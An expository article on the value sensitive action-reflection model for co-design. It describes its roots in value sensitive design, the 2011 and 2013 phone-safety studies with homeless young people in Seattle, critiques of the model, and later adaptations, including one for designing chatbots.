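# The value sensitive action-reflection model for co-design

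## What ideas and earlier work does the model build on?

The value sensitive action-reflection model is a way to run design sessions with people who are not designers. Participants make a first design, then reconsider it in response to prompts about human values, some from stakeholders and some from designers. Yoo, Huldtgren and colleagues introduced the model in *A value sensitive action-reflection model* (2013) at CHI, a major human-computer interaction conference, but most of its parts already existed.

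### Value sensitive design

The model's focus on values comes from value sensitive design, an approach that considers human values throughout the design of a technology. Batya Friedman, one of the model's authors, started this approach with colleagues in the 1990s. In *Value Sensitive Design*, Friedman and Hendry (2019) trace its roots to a 1992 paper by Friedman and Peter Kahn on human agency and responsible computer design. They define a value as anything people consider important in life, with a focus on ethics and morality.

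That definition is loose. Some moral philosophers find it underspecified because it does not settle what ought to matter, while researchers who think that values differ by culture or community suspect it treats too much as universal. Friedman and Hendry leave the dispute open and expect each project team to spell out its own ethical commitments. They also concede that a ready-made list of values can favor people who see their own values in it. The looseness is probably an advantage in a session with members of the public, since participants can say what matters to them before anyone gives them a list.

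Values can also conflict, which the literature calls a value tension. For example, campaign contribution records in the United States were always public for the sake of transparency, but people had to travel to a government office to read them, which gave donors some privacy. Putting the records online reduced that privacy, even though the principle of transparency had not changed.

Value sensitive design combines three kinds of investigation. In a conceptual investigation, the team works out who has a stake in the technology, which values are involved, and what the team means by them. For instance, when Friedman, Kahn and Daniel Howe studied trust online, they defined trust as a relation between people, in which someone is vulnerable to harm from others but believes that those others would not harm them. Other researchers used the same word for computer systems that perform as expected.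 An empirical investigation uses interviews, surveys, observation or experiments to learn how the people concerned understand and rank the values, and whether they act as they say. A technical investigation examines an existing product or a new design. For example, some video systems for colleagues who work apart blur the picture of each office, which protects the privacy of the person in it, while others show a sharp picture, which lets the rest of the group see who is there and what they are doing.

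A project can start with any of the three and usually moves back and forth among them. Delft Design for Values (2024) describes a 2020 proposal by De Reuver and colleagues to add a further step, "reflexivity", which is a continuing check on whether a technology in use still serves important values or raises new problems.

Much of the analysis depends on distinguishing direct stakeholders, who interact with a technology, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it without interacting with it. Friedman and Hendry give the example of a medical records system for doctors, nurses and insurance companies. Patients are indirect stakeholders because the system can help or harm them even if they never use it. One person can hold both roles. A police officer whose patrol car carries a video camera is a direct stakeholder while on duty, and becomes an indirect one if a colleague's car records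 her on an evening walk.

In the 1990s designers mostly spoke of "users", a word that leaves out the patients. The wider term is hard to apply because the list of people a technology might affect has no obvious end. In *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017) advise teams to list as many indirect groups as they can, then give priority to those the technology affects strongly, especially where a moral issue is involved, and to large groups it affects somewhat.

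### Co-design and its difficulty

In co-design, the people concerned make and change designs alongside designers. The practice comes from participatory design, an older tradition of giving people a part in designing the systems they will use. An early paper on the values approach, also titled *Value Sensitive Design*, credits that tradition with building democratic values into its practice. *In pursuit of rigour and accountability in participatory design* (Frauenberger, Good and colleagues, 2015) found that participatory design had come to include a broad spectrum of methods, and argued that its rigor comes from debate, critique and reflection rather than from the standards of laboratory science.

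Friedman and colleagues note that it is often hard to get co-design participants to generate creative ideas or reflect on the ideas they have. Professional designers can rely on training and habit, but someone who has never designed anything may settle on the first workable idea and not think about a bystander it would put at risk.

The model responds to this problem. It introduces prompts after participants have a first design, to widen the co-design space, meaning the range of ideas and solutions they are considering. The subject matter of the prompts comes from value sensitive design, which already had two suitable tools, so Yoo and her co-authors did not have to write the prompts from scratch.

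### Value scenarios

A value scenario is a short story about a technology in use, written to bring out its effects on people and their values. Designers had long used scenarios to work out the features of a product and its immediate setting. Lisa Nathan, Predrag Klasnja and Friedman widened the form in 2007. As Friedman and colleagues describe it, a value scenario emphasizes six things:

- implications for direct and indirect stakeholders
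- key values
- widespread use
- indirect impacts
- longer-term use
- systemic effects

A writer can give some of these more weight than others.

At first designers wrote the stories for their own use. In 2010 Alexei Czeskis and colleagues wrote about 20 of them while planning a study of phone applications that let parents monitor teenagers. In one, a father named Paul hears from a coworker that any parent who does not track a child's phone is negligent. He secretly installs an application that can read his son's text messages and switch on the phone's microphone. He finds that his son has been telling him the truth. He also learns a lot about his son's best friend, and wonders whether he is now spying on the friend too and whether he should tell the friend's parents. Then the son catches him looking, and their relationship never quite recovers. Designers working from a list of the application's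 features would probably not have thought of the best friend, an indirect stakeholder, or of the pressure that one parent's tracking puts on another.

Scenarios like these depend on what their writers can imagine. Researchers can imagine a suburban father without much trouble, but life on the street is harder for them to imagine. For *Improving the Safety of Homeless Young People with Mobile Phones* (2011), Woelfer, Iverson and colleagues therefore had participants write the scenarios instead.

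### Envisioning Cards

Only the designers used the other tool, the Envisioning Cards, a set of 32 cards that Friedman, Nathan, Shaun Kane and John Lin published in 2011. The cards are grouped under four criteria: stakeholders, time, values and pervasiveness (roughly, what happens when a technology spreads widely). The front of each card has a title and an evocative image. The back repeats the title and adds the criterion, an explanation of the theme and a focused design activity.

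One card in the stakeholders group, for example, is titled "Indirect Stakeholders". One side has a picture to prompt thought, and the other has a task that applies the theme to whatever the team is designing. Titles from the other groups include "Reappropriation" (time), "Value Tensions" (values) and "Crossing National Boundaries" (pervasiveness). The themes are not tied to a particular technology, and designers have used the cards on subjects as different as cloud computing and persuasion techniques. A value scenario is much more specific because it puts a person in a situation, and a participant can check a design directly against that situation.

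The *Envisioning Cards* set has grown since the model appeared. The second edition (Friedman, Nathan and colleagues, 2024) combines the original cards with a 2018 supplement on designing across several generations, and has 42 cards in five groups.

### The 2011 study of phones and safety

The scenarios that Yoo and her co-authors later used as prompts came from the 2011 study. It took place in Seattle's University District, a neighborhood next to the University of Washington where an alliance of nine agencies serves homeless young people. Two of the researchers, Woelfer and Hendry, already knew the agencies well. For *Stabilizing Homeless Young People with Information and Place*, they had spent 10 months studying how the alliance used brochures, flyers and other information resources. Volunteer work at a community technology center had also earned the team some trust, which mattered because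 the study asked people where they felt safe.

Woelfer and colleagues worked with 43 people in four groups. They treated homeless young people as the main direct stakeholders and the other three groups as indirect stakeholders.

| Group | Participants | How they took part |
|---|---|---|
| Homeless young people | 19 (14 men, 5 women, aged 19–32) | two group interviews at a drop-in center |
| Service providers | 4 (all women) | one group interview at work |
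| Police officers | 2 (from the university police) | interview at work |
| Community members | 18 (14 men, 4 women, aged 18–84) | individual interviews at a street fair |

The groups are very uneven in size, and two campus officers cannot represent a city's police. Most of the homeless participants were familiar with the technology, since 11 of the 19 owned a mobile phone at the time and five more had owned one before.

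Each participant drew on a map, filled in a survey, wrote a scenario and then joined a discussion. The researchers left "safety" undefined so that participants would show what they meant by it.

For the map exercise, which the researchers call a value sketch, participants marked safe places in green and unsafe places in red, once for daytime and once for night. The analysis covered 50 maps from 25 people. It left out the community members' maps, which did not address safety for homeless young people. The young people largely agreed about which types of place were safe or unsafe. They marked service agencies green 28 times out of 32 and churches 10 times out of 11. They marked bars red all eight times, and the area around the fraternity houses was red on all four maps that showed it. The university campus, which many residents would presumably call safe, was red on six maps out of seven. The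 young people also marked a larger share of places as unsafe at night than by day (42% against 29%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

The researchers used written scenarios to learn who is dangerous to whom and how a phone is involved, since maps reveal little about either. Participants had to write a story, real or fictional and of any length, about how a cell phone could help keep a homeless young person safe. The researchers allowed fiction because they thought people who could disguise the facts would be more willing to reveal intimate or risky ideas. They had some reason to worry about candor, as one young person said in the discussion, "Letting people know where I feel safe, makes me feel less safe." Another wrote a fairy tale in which a big bad wolf is hunting for squatters, so one little pig phones a second, who finds the third by word of mouth. The researchers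 read it as a story about warning friends that the police are near.

The 43 scenarios averaged 44 words. In about half, something bad happens and the person in trouble phones for help. Woelfer and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the groups, though with samples this small only a very large difference would have shown up.

The less common stories are more interesting for a designer. A young man wanted to record police officers when they harassed him. A service provider imagined a young woman photographing a man harassing her and sending the picture to the police. A young woman wrote that a hitchhiker who holds a phone to her ear is less likely to attract a "weirdo", which works even if she isn't calling anyone. Another participant warned that an expensive phone could make a bad situation worse.

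In these stories, the police are both a danger and a source of help. No map by a homeless young person included a positive remark about them, but in the discussions and scenarios young people indicated that they would call the police in some emergencies. One young man doubted that phones keep anyone safe, because a person who reports a crime "might get beat up later for snitching". People who have not called the police face the same risk, because onlookers cannot tell whether someone on the phone is talking to a friend or to an officer. A community member also questioned whether the police would come.

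Because of this tension, a phone with a prominent emergency button looks like a much worse design than it did at first. Woelfer and colleagues instead proposed a phone that would let its owner call for help or record an incident without anyone noticing, for instance with a panic button that works by touch. They also suggested ways to alert a changing circle of trusted friends, and listed general requirements, including low cost, resistance to rain and repeated drops, and a way to charge the phone without a power outlet.

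They did not build such a phone. They planned to use the scenarios as prompts when people later considered specific designs, and Yoo and her co-authors used them this way in 2013.

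## How does a session based on the model work?

Friedman and Hendry summarize a session in a diagram that shows a stakeholder prompt and a designer prompt widening the co-design space. The diagram has the label "reflection on action" twice and "reflection in action" once. Presumably participants reflect on action each time a prompt interrupts them, and in action while making or changing the design.

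### The ideas in the diagram

Designers had long used the term "design space" for the range of solutions open to them. In *Experiencing, Exploring and Experimenting in and with Co-Design Spaces*, Sanders and Westerlund (2011) adapted the term for projects that include non-designers. They describe a co-design space as usually belonging to the earliest stage of a project and relying on designers and non-designers being creative together. It also tends to involve very complex problems, such as how to change people's behavior or transform an organization, and the result is often an experience rather than an object. How to keep a homeless young person safe is a problem of this kind, even if the object being designed is a phone.

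Sanders and Westerlund also deny that any design space exists objectively. On this view, the space consists of the solutions participants can think of at that moment, so a story about a situation none of them has been in can make it larger.

The two kinds of reflection come from Donald Schön, who studied how professionals think as they work. Reflection-in-action means thinking about what one is doing while doing it. For example, someone shaping a phone out of clay notices that her thumb can't reach a button, and moves the button. Reflection-on-action means stepping back to think about work already done. For example, she puts the clay phone down and considers what would happen if somebody stole the real one.

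Friedman and Hendry quote Schön's 1987 remark that designers' moves almost always have unintended consequences. Many of those consequences appear only when other people use the product, so a participant who is busy with the clay will probably miss them. The prompts give her a reason to stop and look for them.

### The steps

Friedman and Hendry's account of the 2013 study gives most of the detail about how to run a session:

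1. The facilitators give participants a design brief. In the study, the brief was to make a prototype of a cell phone that might help keep a homeless young person safe, and it added that there were no right answers.
2. Participants make a first design, such as a sketch or a rough model in paper or clay.
3. The facilitators introduce a prompt. In the study, participants received 11 of the value scenarios from the 2011 research and chose one.
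4. Participants consider their design in the situation the scenario describes. On a sheet, they record any changes they would make or explain why the design needs none.
5. The facilitators introduce a prompt of the other kind, such as an Envisioning Card, and participants reconsider the design again.

Friedman and colleagues' sample instruction is to revise the design "if needed", so participants can leave it unchanged. This option is important because, if participants had to change something every time, the team could not tell a real improvement from an attempt to be cooperative. When participants write down why they left the design alone, the team can also check whether they understood the problem.

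It is less clear whether the order of the prompts matters. Shahin, Hussain and colleagues (2021), in *Operationalizing Human Values in Software Engineering*, surveyed 51 methods for building values into software, including this one, and describe the stakeholder prompt as the first and the designer prompt as the second. In their general description, Friedman and Hendry write only that prompts come "at various points" in the activity, without fixing an order, so the order is probably a feature of the study and not a rule of the model. A team that wants to compare the two kinds of prompt should vary the order, because participants who reach the second prompt have already reconsidered their design once.

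*Value Sensitive Action Reflection Model*, a how-to page for practitioners, describes a somewhat different session. It recommends a team of at least four people, who revise their first design once from a stakeholder's perspective and once from a user's, then demonstrate the result and reflect on it. The final demonstration seems useful. But the two perspectives don't match the two prompts, which differ in who wrote them. Users are also stakeholders, so a team that follows the page could skip the general questions that a designer prompt is supposed to raise.

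### Why the prompts come after a first design

The team hands out the scenarios once there is a prototype rather than at the start, partly because reflection-on-action needs some finished work to reflect on. Another reason is that Friedman and Hendry have often found it unhelpful to ask stakeholders to balance two values in the abstract, for instance by setting a slider between reputation and trust. People gave more useful answers about how a specific feature affects a specific value, and a prototype has specific features.

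The delay may also help participants' confidence. Sanders and Westerlund note that people who join a co-design session may feel they are not creative. A participant who has already made something has some evidence that she is creative before she hears about problems with her design. The delay also lets the team compare the designs from before and after each prompt.

One drawback is that people can become attached to their first idea and respond to a serious problem with a small fix. If they had seen the same scenario at the start, they might have come up with a completely different design.

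### What each kind of prompt adds

A stakeholder prompt adds a situation that its writer has lived through or can imagine in detail. According to Shahin and colleagues, it directs attention to the particular social and technical setting in which people would use the new tool. They also cite the 2013 paper, among others, for the point that people seldom reveal their values right away. A scenario may also help with this, because a participant can discuss a danger in someone else's story without saying whether she faces it herself.

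A designer prompt adds general concerns that people easily neglect. Two of the four criteria behind the Envisioning Cards, time and pervasiveness, are about the future, and even professional designers find long-term and society-wide effects hard to anticipate. Someone writing about a bad night on the street is unlikely to mention what happens after ten years, or when everyone in the city owns the device. But because the cards are meant to suit any technology, participants can't learn from them that onlookers may mistake a call to a friend for a call to the police.

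### An invented example

Suppose a school district asks a group of parents to design an app that tracks the school bus. Their first design shows the bus on a map. When a child gets on or off, it also sends every adult on the child's school record a message naming the stop.

The stakeholder prompt is a scenario written by a mother from another school. She and her son have moved across town to hide from her former partner, whose name is still on the boy's record. One afternoon the former partner opens the app and learns where the boy gets off the bus. None of the parents had thought of this. They change the design so that only adults approved by the child's main caregiver can see the child's location, while everyone else sees only whether the bus is late.

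Another group of parents might have designed an app that shows how many minutes late the bus is and nothing about individual children. They could reasonably write on their sheet that the scenario requires no change to their app.

The designer prompt is a card about time, with the task of imagining the app after ten years of use. The card does not mention buses or former partners. The first group realizes that it never decided how long to keep the records. After a few years, the records would show where each child got off on every school day, and anyone who obtained them could work out a family's routine. The parents decide to delete records after 30 days, which they think is long enough to look into a complaint about a missed stop.

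These changes create new problems. A father who shares custody and has never harmed anyone may be unable to see where his daughter is because her mother won't approve him. If a parent accuses a driver of something that happened two months ago, the driver can no longer use the records to clear his name. The group included no driver who could point this out.

### Are the values still chosen in advance?

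In 2009 Christopher Le Dantec and colleagues argued that value sensitive design relied too much on values that researchers had classified in advance. The criticism predates the Envisioning Cards, but *The Moral-IT Deck* (2020) treats it as relevant to them too. That paper describes another set of cards for discussing the ethics of technology. The deck's designers responded to the criticism by putting questions on their cards, so that the answers would start a discussion, and by stating that their list of values was not exhaustive.

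Friedman and Hendry see some use in lists of values, which can get a team started quickly and make values a legitimate topic in a workplace where people don't normally discuss them. But they accept that any list is incomplete, and they recommend combining it with methods, such as the action-reflection model, that draw values from the people concerned.

Stakeholder prompts address much of the objection because the writer of a scenario does not have to choose a value from a list, or even name one. The mother in the bus example only has to describe what happened to her.

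Researchers still make important choices. In both the 2011 and 2013 studies, they chose safety as the subject. Participants in 2013 saw only 11 of the 43 scenarios, so someone had to choose which ones. The designer prompts also bring back the designers' own categories. A team could reduce its influence by asking for stories about a technology without naming a value, and by letting stakeholders select the scenarios. If the school district asked for stories about child safety, it might well get the mother's story, but probably not one from a driver who resents being tracked all day.

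### Who decides which revisions matter?

Another objection is that value sensitive design lacks an ethical theory. Conwill, Levis and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for the Common Good*, attribute this objection to Noëmi Manders-Huits. She argued that when designers ask stakeholders for their values, they learn what people want, which may differ from what people ought to want. Designers then cannot separate "genuine moral values from mere preferences, wishes and whims". Alina Huldtgren, who helped develop the action-reflection model, also argued with Naomi Jacobs that value sensitive design needs an explicit ethical theory.

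The objection applies to the model because participants produce revisions and no step ranks them. Some revisions are easy to rank without a theory. If one parent wants to hide a child's stop from a violent man and another wants a cartoon bus on the map, the first request clearly matters more. The father who shares custody is a harder case because he and the mother both have a moral claim. Participants could also agree on something unfair. If every parent wanted a camera on the driver for the whole shift, the sheets would show unanimous support, and no one would have had to justify the camera to the driver.

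Value sensitive design has a separate method, called value dams and flows, for narrowing down options. The team first removes any option that even a small share of stakeholders strongly oppose, then favors those that many find appealing. Projects have used a threshold of about 7–10% for the first step, though Friedman and Hendry regard the right figure as an open question. In a school of 200 families, one mother in hiding represents only 0.5% of families, so the method would keep the feature that endangers her unless other families objected on her behalf. The number of people who strongly object is a poor guide to how good their reasons are.

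An ethical theory could protect her if it ruled out exposing anyone to serious violence for other people's convenience. But someone has to choose the theory. Conwill and colleagues chose Catholic Social Teaching, the part of Catholic doctrine about human dignity and the common good, and used it to identify seven design patterns for social media. This gives designers a clear standard, but parents who are not Catholic may want to know why it should govern their school bus. Bringing a theory to a session is also open to Le Dantec's objection, because the theory is one more thing designers have decided in advance.

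How much this objection matters depends on how a team uses the results. A session can widen the range of ideas without ranking them, and someone can judge them later. The objection is much more serious if the team assumes that a design is ethically better just because participants revised it after a prompt about values.

Hendry, Friedman and Ballard (2021) offer a partial defense in *Value sensitive design as a formative framework*. They call value sensitive design "formative", meaning that it guides designers within bounds without prescribing steps, and compare it to a compass. They contrast it with IEEE P7000, an engineering standard then in development that built ethical methods into a fixed software development sequence. Their description suits the action-reflection model because a team can change the prompts or their order.

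It doesn't answer Manders-Huits's complaint that there is no standard for deciding which values count, however, because a team could adopt such a standard without following fixed steps. Hendry and colleagues do not discuss ethical theory, but they commit designers to addressing the interests of both direct and indirect stakeholders, which has some moral content. In the bus example, this commitment would bring the driver into the discussion, but the parents would still not know how much weight to give his interests.

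Friedman and Hendry come closer to an answer when they advise each team to identify at the outset the values its project explicitly supports. These values can come from a principled analysis, negotiation in a public process or the project's funding. The bus team could announce before anyone starts sketching that no feature may reveal a child's location to a person the family is hiding from. It would then have a reason to keep the mother's revision even if most parents found it inconvenient. But that reason is only as good as the process used to choose the value, and a value adopted because a funder requires it could be as arbitrary as the whims that worried Manders-Huits.

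## How was the model tested, and what did the study find?

Yoo and colleagues tried out the model with homeless young people, service providers and police officers, who designed phones to help keep homeless young people safe. Friedman and Hendry, two of the study's five authors, describe the work in their book as an example of how to use value scenarios. They explain the tasks and show three of the prototypes, but do not give the number of participants, the length and setting of the sessions, the coding method, or a count of the changes after each prompt. Their description is good evidence that people from these groups can produce imaginative designs, but much weaker evidence that the prompts improved those designs.

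### Who took part

All three groups had also taken part in the 2011 study. Its fourth group, community members, did not take part in 2013, although the prompts came from a pool that included their stories. Their absence matters because they may have different interests. Woelfer and Hendry, who wrote the part of Friedman and Hendry's book on homeless young people, note that business owners and homeowners may resent service agencies for attracting homeless people to a neighborhood. A shopkeeper might also object to a device that can film outside the shop.

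The groups that did take part have uneasy relations with one another. Woelfer and Hendry write that homeless young people generally distrust adults and institutions such as schools, courts and social services, which have repeatedly failed them. Agency staff feel responsible for young people's welfare, but young people may find this paternalistic and assert their independence in ways that put them at risk.

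The captions in the book credit each prototype to a single group, so the groups probably worked separately. If so, a young person could design a device for avoiding the police without an officer present, but nobody from another group could object to a design as it was being made, and any objection had to come from a prompt.

### The tasks

The 2013 brief closely follows the wording of the 2011 brief but requires a prototype instead of a story. Because the tasks are so similar, the old stories were easy to apply to the new designs.

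The brief also assumes that a phone is part of the answer. In 2011 one participant, a young man, wrote that phones don't keep people safe, a point that is much harder to make with a prototype.

Participants drew sketches and built models from paper, clay and other craft materials. Friedman and Hendry recommend simple prototypes like these for studying the effects of a technology that nobody has built yet. Making them requires no technical skill, and participants can include functions that would be expensive or impossible to engineer. But the models don't work, so participants have to imagine how a real phone might fail, for example by running out of power or calling the wrong person.

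For the stakeholder prompt, participants chose one of 11 scenarios from the 2011 study. This let them avoid stories too close to their own bad experiences, but it also let them choose, perhaps unintentionally, a situation their design already handled. For example, someone who had designed a phone that called for help after a fall could pick a story about an accident and truthfully report that the phone needed no changes. Assigning the scenarios at random would have made this a harder test of the designs.

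Participants then recorded their intentions on specification sheets, which is easier than producing working designs. A participant could write "make it waterproof" without working out how to keep the charging port dry.

The study used the Envisioning Cards as the designer prompt. The cards' creators intended them for everyday design practice and tested early versions in university design classes in the United States and Sweden and in two professional courses. In response to feedback, they added themes and reworked the activities before publishing the set in 2011. The 2013 study instead used the cards with people who were not designers. Friedman and Hendry write that the cards supported these participants' active involvement, but they do not say which cards were used or describe a change that resulted from one.

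### Three prototypes

Friedman and Hendry show two prototypes by homeless young people and one by police officers.

| Prototype | Designed by | Form | Main functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed Delusions | Homeless young people | A flying robot in a symbiotic relationship with its owner | Warns that police are coming; has sophisticated communication functions |
| Hassle Free | Homeless young people | A light wearable phone with a controller between thumb and index finger, an earpiece on the fingertip and a foldout screen | Detects falls and other bodily harm and automatically calls for help |
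| INDESTRUCTIBLE | Police officers | A waterproof, very durable phone that bends so that the owner can fasten it to the body | Has a camera and screen for contact with health professionals or service providers; protects against theft; charges from sunlight |

Hassle Free seems designed for sudden danger in which its owner may be unable to react. In 2011, Woelfer and colleagues suggested a panic button that works by touch, but an unconscious person can't press it. Hassle Free makes the call without any action by its owner. It is also discreet, which probably makes it less attractive to thieves.

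The automatic call has its own risks. The description does not specify who receives it. An ambulance would be welcome after a bad fall, but if the police came too, onlookers might conclude that the owner had called them. The 2011 participants had described how dangerous it is to look like a "snitch", and the owner would not have chosen to make this call. A false alarm could also bring strangers to where someone was sleeping out of sight.

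INDESTRUCTIBLE is better suited to slower problems, such as illness, bad weather or losing touch with people who could help. Its toughness matches several of the requirements that Woelfer and colleagues had listed. Woelfer and Hendry report that some young people charge their phones at secluded outlets on private property, and that doing such private things in public places can lead to an arrest for trespassing. Solar charging would help the phone's owner avoid some encounters with the police, though the officers who designed it may not have had this in mind.

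The video link is useful only if young people want to talk to the professionals at the other end. Many distrust social services, and some might see a camera linked to an agency as a form of supervision. Still, the officers may be right about the longer term. Woelfer and Hendry write that agencies that build healthy relationships between adults and young people are thought to provide a critical step out of homelessness in many cases. Hassle Free may help someone get through a bad night, but the functions described would do little to help them find housing.

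Both phones would also create work for other people. An agency that offered video calls might need night staff, who would become direct stakeholders. Service providers would be well placed to point this out, but they could not have told the officers during the session if the groups worked separately.

Failed Delusions is the least practical of the three because a drop-in center could not provide flying robots, but it makes its designers' concerns very clear. They treat the police as a danger to avoid, as did the young person who wrote the 2011 fairy tale about a wolf hunting for squatters. They also gave the owner a companion, an idea that a team asking only about phone features would probably have missed.

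Three prototypes are too few to show that young people want protection from sudden harm and from the police, while officers want young people to stay in touch with services. None of the prototypes is by service providers, and even the 43 scenarios from 2011 showed no statistically significant differences between the groups.

### Keeping the phone

Hassle Free and INDESTRUCTIBLE can protect only someone who still has the phone. Woelfer and Hendry had reason to doubt that homeless young people would keep one for long. In a related project, they and their colleagues taught digital media skills to about 100 homeless young people in about 20 classes, and gave iPods to those who completed a class. They later asked some graduates what had happened to their iPods.

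They draw two general findings from those interviews and the phone studies. First, whether young people keep a device often depends on immediate needs, such as getting money for food or rent, or creating or returning goodwill among friends and family. Second, devices create new vulnerabilities because they depend on electricity and internet access, which homeless young people have to find in public places. Woelfer and Hendry conclude that the design of a safety application has to allow for devices that "come and go frequently", because young people still need safety when they don't have a device.

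This makes INDESTRUCTIBLE's theft protection less attractive. Locking the phone to its first owner would deter thieves, but it could also stop the owner from selling the phone to pay rent or lending it to a friend in trouble. One alternative would be to store emergency contacts and recordings in an account that works on any borrowed phone, though the owner would then need internet access and have to remember a password.

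A scenario in which someone sells a phone to buy food would have made participants face this problem directly. The 2011 brief was less likely to prompt such a scenario because it focused on how a phone could help keep someone safe and didn't cover what happens when the phone is gone.

### Did the prompts make a difference?

In their survey of software engineering methods, Shahin and colleagues report that the prompts increased the number of ideas and led to divergent thinking, in which participants explored a wider range of possibilities. Friedman and Hendry write more cautiously that the team used the prompts "to stimulate iterative design", which describes the purpose of the prompts but not how well they worked. They give no count of ideas before and after a prompt, so their account can't confirm the survey's claim.

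The three prototypes don't settle the matter either, because the captions don't indicate whether they show the designs before or after the prompts. Solar charging, for example, would count in favor of the prompts only if the officers added it after reading a story about someone with a dead battery, but it could have been in their first sketch.

Even a clear increase in ideas could have another cause. The prompts gave participants more time and an explicit request to look at their designs again, and many people would probably think of something new with those alone, without reading a scenario. Ruling this out requires a comparison group with the same extra time and the same request but no prompt. Friedman and Hendry mention no such group.

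If everyone received the scenario before the card, the order could also distort a comparison between the two. Participants may have fixed the obvious problems before they saw the card, which would make the card look less useful than it is. They may also have got better at revising with practice, which would make the card look more useful than it is.

A better test would randomly assign participants to four conditions: no prompt, a scenario, a card, or both. Everyone would have equal time, and half of those with both prompts would see the card first. Judges would then rate the designs without knowing which condition each came from. Some of the judges should be homeless young people, who are more likely than researchers to notice that a feature would get someone hurt.

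Such a test would be hard to run with this population. The 2011 study had 19 homeless participants, which would leave about five in each condition. With so few people, one unusually inventive participant could change the result. Researchers would probably need to work with agencies in several cities, or first test the prompts with a group that is easier to recruit.

The judges would also need to do more than count ideas. Suppose one participant adds a loud siren to Hassle Free, which might frighten off an attacker but could also reveal where the owner sleeps. Another participant reads the story about snitching and removes the automatic call. The phone may then be safer for some owners, but it would no longer help someone who is unconscious. A count would favor the siren in both comparisons, and a participant who had good reasons for changing nothing would get no credit.

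### Were any of the designs built?

Friedman and Hendry describe the project as an investigation of early-stage concepts and report no working version of any prototype. The study therefore provides no evidence that these phones would make anyone safer. It also leaves practical questions open, such as whether Hassle Free could distinguish an assault from someone dropping onto a mattress.

One reason to be slow to build a phone like this is that a faulty safety device could do real harm if its owner took risks because of it. In other work with homeless young people, Woelfer and Hendry adopted precaution as their main value as designers. As they explain in Friedman and Hendry's book, this meant proceeding carefully and being willing to decide against intervening.

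The team could have learned more about the designs without building them. In an earlier project on the brochures and flyers in service agencies, Woelfer and Hendry made physical prototypes of new ways to present the material and showed them in three videos, each one and a half to three and a half minutes long. The videos led the agency to reconsider how it presented the material. The team could have shown other young people a similar video of Hassle Free and asked whether they would wear it and whom they would want it to call.

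### What the authors leave open

Six years after the study, some of the most important questions about the cards were still open. In her part of Friedman and Hendry's book, Lisa Nathan, one of the cards' creators, asks whether design teams already consider such values without any intervention, in which case they may not need a toolkit. She also asks how researchers could measure the effectiveness of the four criteria behind the cards. Her questions are mainly about professional designers, but the same doubts apply to the 2013 participants. Homeless young people hardly need a card to remind them that a phone can be stolen, but a card about what happens when everybody in the city owns the device may be more useful to them.

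Friedman and Hendry also acknowledge that value sensitive design has not explicitly addressed how to handle power differences between stakeholders. These differences were large in this study, since one group of participants could arrest members of another. The sessions let each group develop its own ideas, but a city with money for only one device would have to choose among them. Police officers would probably have more influence over that choice than the young people who would carry the phone, and would be unlikely to choose the robot that warns its owner when police are coming.

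## Who has used the model since, and what did they change?

Later researchers have mostly included the model in lists of methods or borrowed parts of it. At least two projects from 2023 adapted it, one for chatbots and one for virtual reality, but neither repeated the 2013 procedure.

### Lists of methods

The model appears in a 2017 list of 14 value sensitive design methods and in a list of 17 in Friedman and Hendry's 2019 book. Both lists cite only the 2013 paper as the model's foundational study. Friedman and Hendry also worked on that paper, so the lists show that the model's creators still recommended it, but not that anyone else had adopted it.

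The software engineering survey by Shahin and colleagues is better evidence of outside interest. By March 2021, the 2013 paper had 99 citations on Google Scholar, compared with an average of 68.6 for the 51 papers in the survey. One paper with 1,368 citations raises that average, and half of the papers had about 20 or fewer. But a citation can be a passing mention, so the count is weak evidence of how many teams ran a session.

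Shahin and colleagues class the model as a "solution proposal", their term for a paper that introduces a method, usually without thorough validation. This is normal for the field, since 29 of the 51 papers are in the same class and only six examine what happened when people used a method in practice.

The survey also points to a practical weakness. Shahin and colleagues list the documents that each design method produces, such as diagrams or tables of values, and they list none for the action-reflection model. The Value Story Workshop, a method by Harbers and colleagues, produces sentences in a fixed form that many software teams already use. Participants identify the stakeholders and their values, sometimes with the help of the Envisioning Cards. They then describe situations that affect those values and turn each situation into a requirement, such as "As a homeless young person, I want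 to call for help silently in order to support my safety." A developer can put that sentence straight onto a task list, which is harder to do with a clay phone. But a clay phone can show how the device would sit in someone's hand, which participants may never think to write down.

The how-to page *Value Sensitive Action Reflection Model*, part of a collection called Everyday Ethics, replaces the model's two prompts with two perspectives, a stakeholder's and a user's. It doesn't mention value scenarios or the Envisioning Cards, and leaves the choice of materials to the organizer. A team can therefore run the exercise without collecting any stories beforehand, but participants then have only their own ideas about other people to work with. A police officer who tries to think like a homeless young person may imagine someone who would want a phone that calls the police automatically. Telling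 the officer to imagine harder probably wouldn't correct that mistake, but a real story about the danger of looking like a "snitch" could.

### A framework for designing chatbots

The most developed adaptation is for conversational agents, such as chatbots and voice assistants. Sadek, Calvo and Mougenot (2023) describe three activities in *The Value-Sensitive Conversational Agent Co-Design Framework* and credit the 2013 model for their structure. In each activity, the team building the agent works on one task while external stakeholders, such as future users and domain experts, work separately on another. The two groups then meet to combine their results.

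| Activity | Team building the agent | External stakeholders | Both groups together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | List what the technology can do, with metaphors to explain it | Write value scenarios about the agent in use | Match capabilities to scenarios |
| Requirements | Turn the matches into design requirements | Identify, categorize and rank the values behind the matches | Discuss conflicts and agree on requirements |
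| Prototype | Draw flowcharts of conversations | Draw flowcharts of conversations | Act out both versions and discuss the differences |

Suppose a clinic wants a chatbot that books appointments. On a card, a patient writes a scenario in which her husband picks up her phone and reads a reminder about a test she hasn't mentioned to him. The developers have written "sends reminders" on one of their cards. When the groups put the two cards together, they see that the feature could reveal her test to him. The patients name privacy as the value, and the groups agree on a requirement that reminders give the time of an appointment but not the reason for it. Later, when they act out a conversation, someone notices that the chatbot mentions the test before it has checked who is typing.

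Stakeholders here write their scenarios first and the prototype comes last, whereas participants in the 2013 study already had a design when they read a scenario. Nobody can become attached to an early design, but the writers have to imagine an agent that no one has sketched. To help them, Sadek and colleagues supply a list of common design decisions, such as whether the agent uses voice or text and what personality it has. A patient who would rather the clinic answered its phone won't find that option on the list, but she can still write a scenario about it, and the worksheet has a space for scenarios that no capability addresses.

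The people who write the scenarios are also now in the room, so participants can ask them what a story means, which they couldn't do in 2013. The patient can explain why a vague reminder would be safe and a detailed one would not. But she has to do this in front of people who work for a clinic she depends on, and she may prefer to keep quiet. An old story from an anonymous stranger avoids that problem. Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the framework does not fully deal with power hierarchies between participants.

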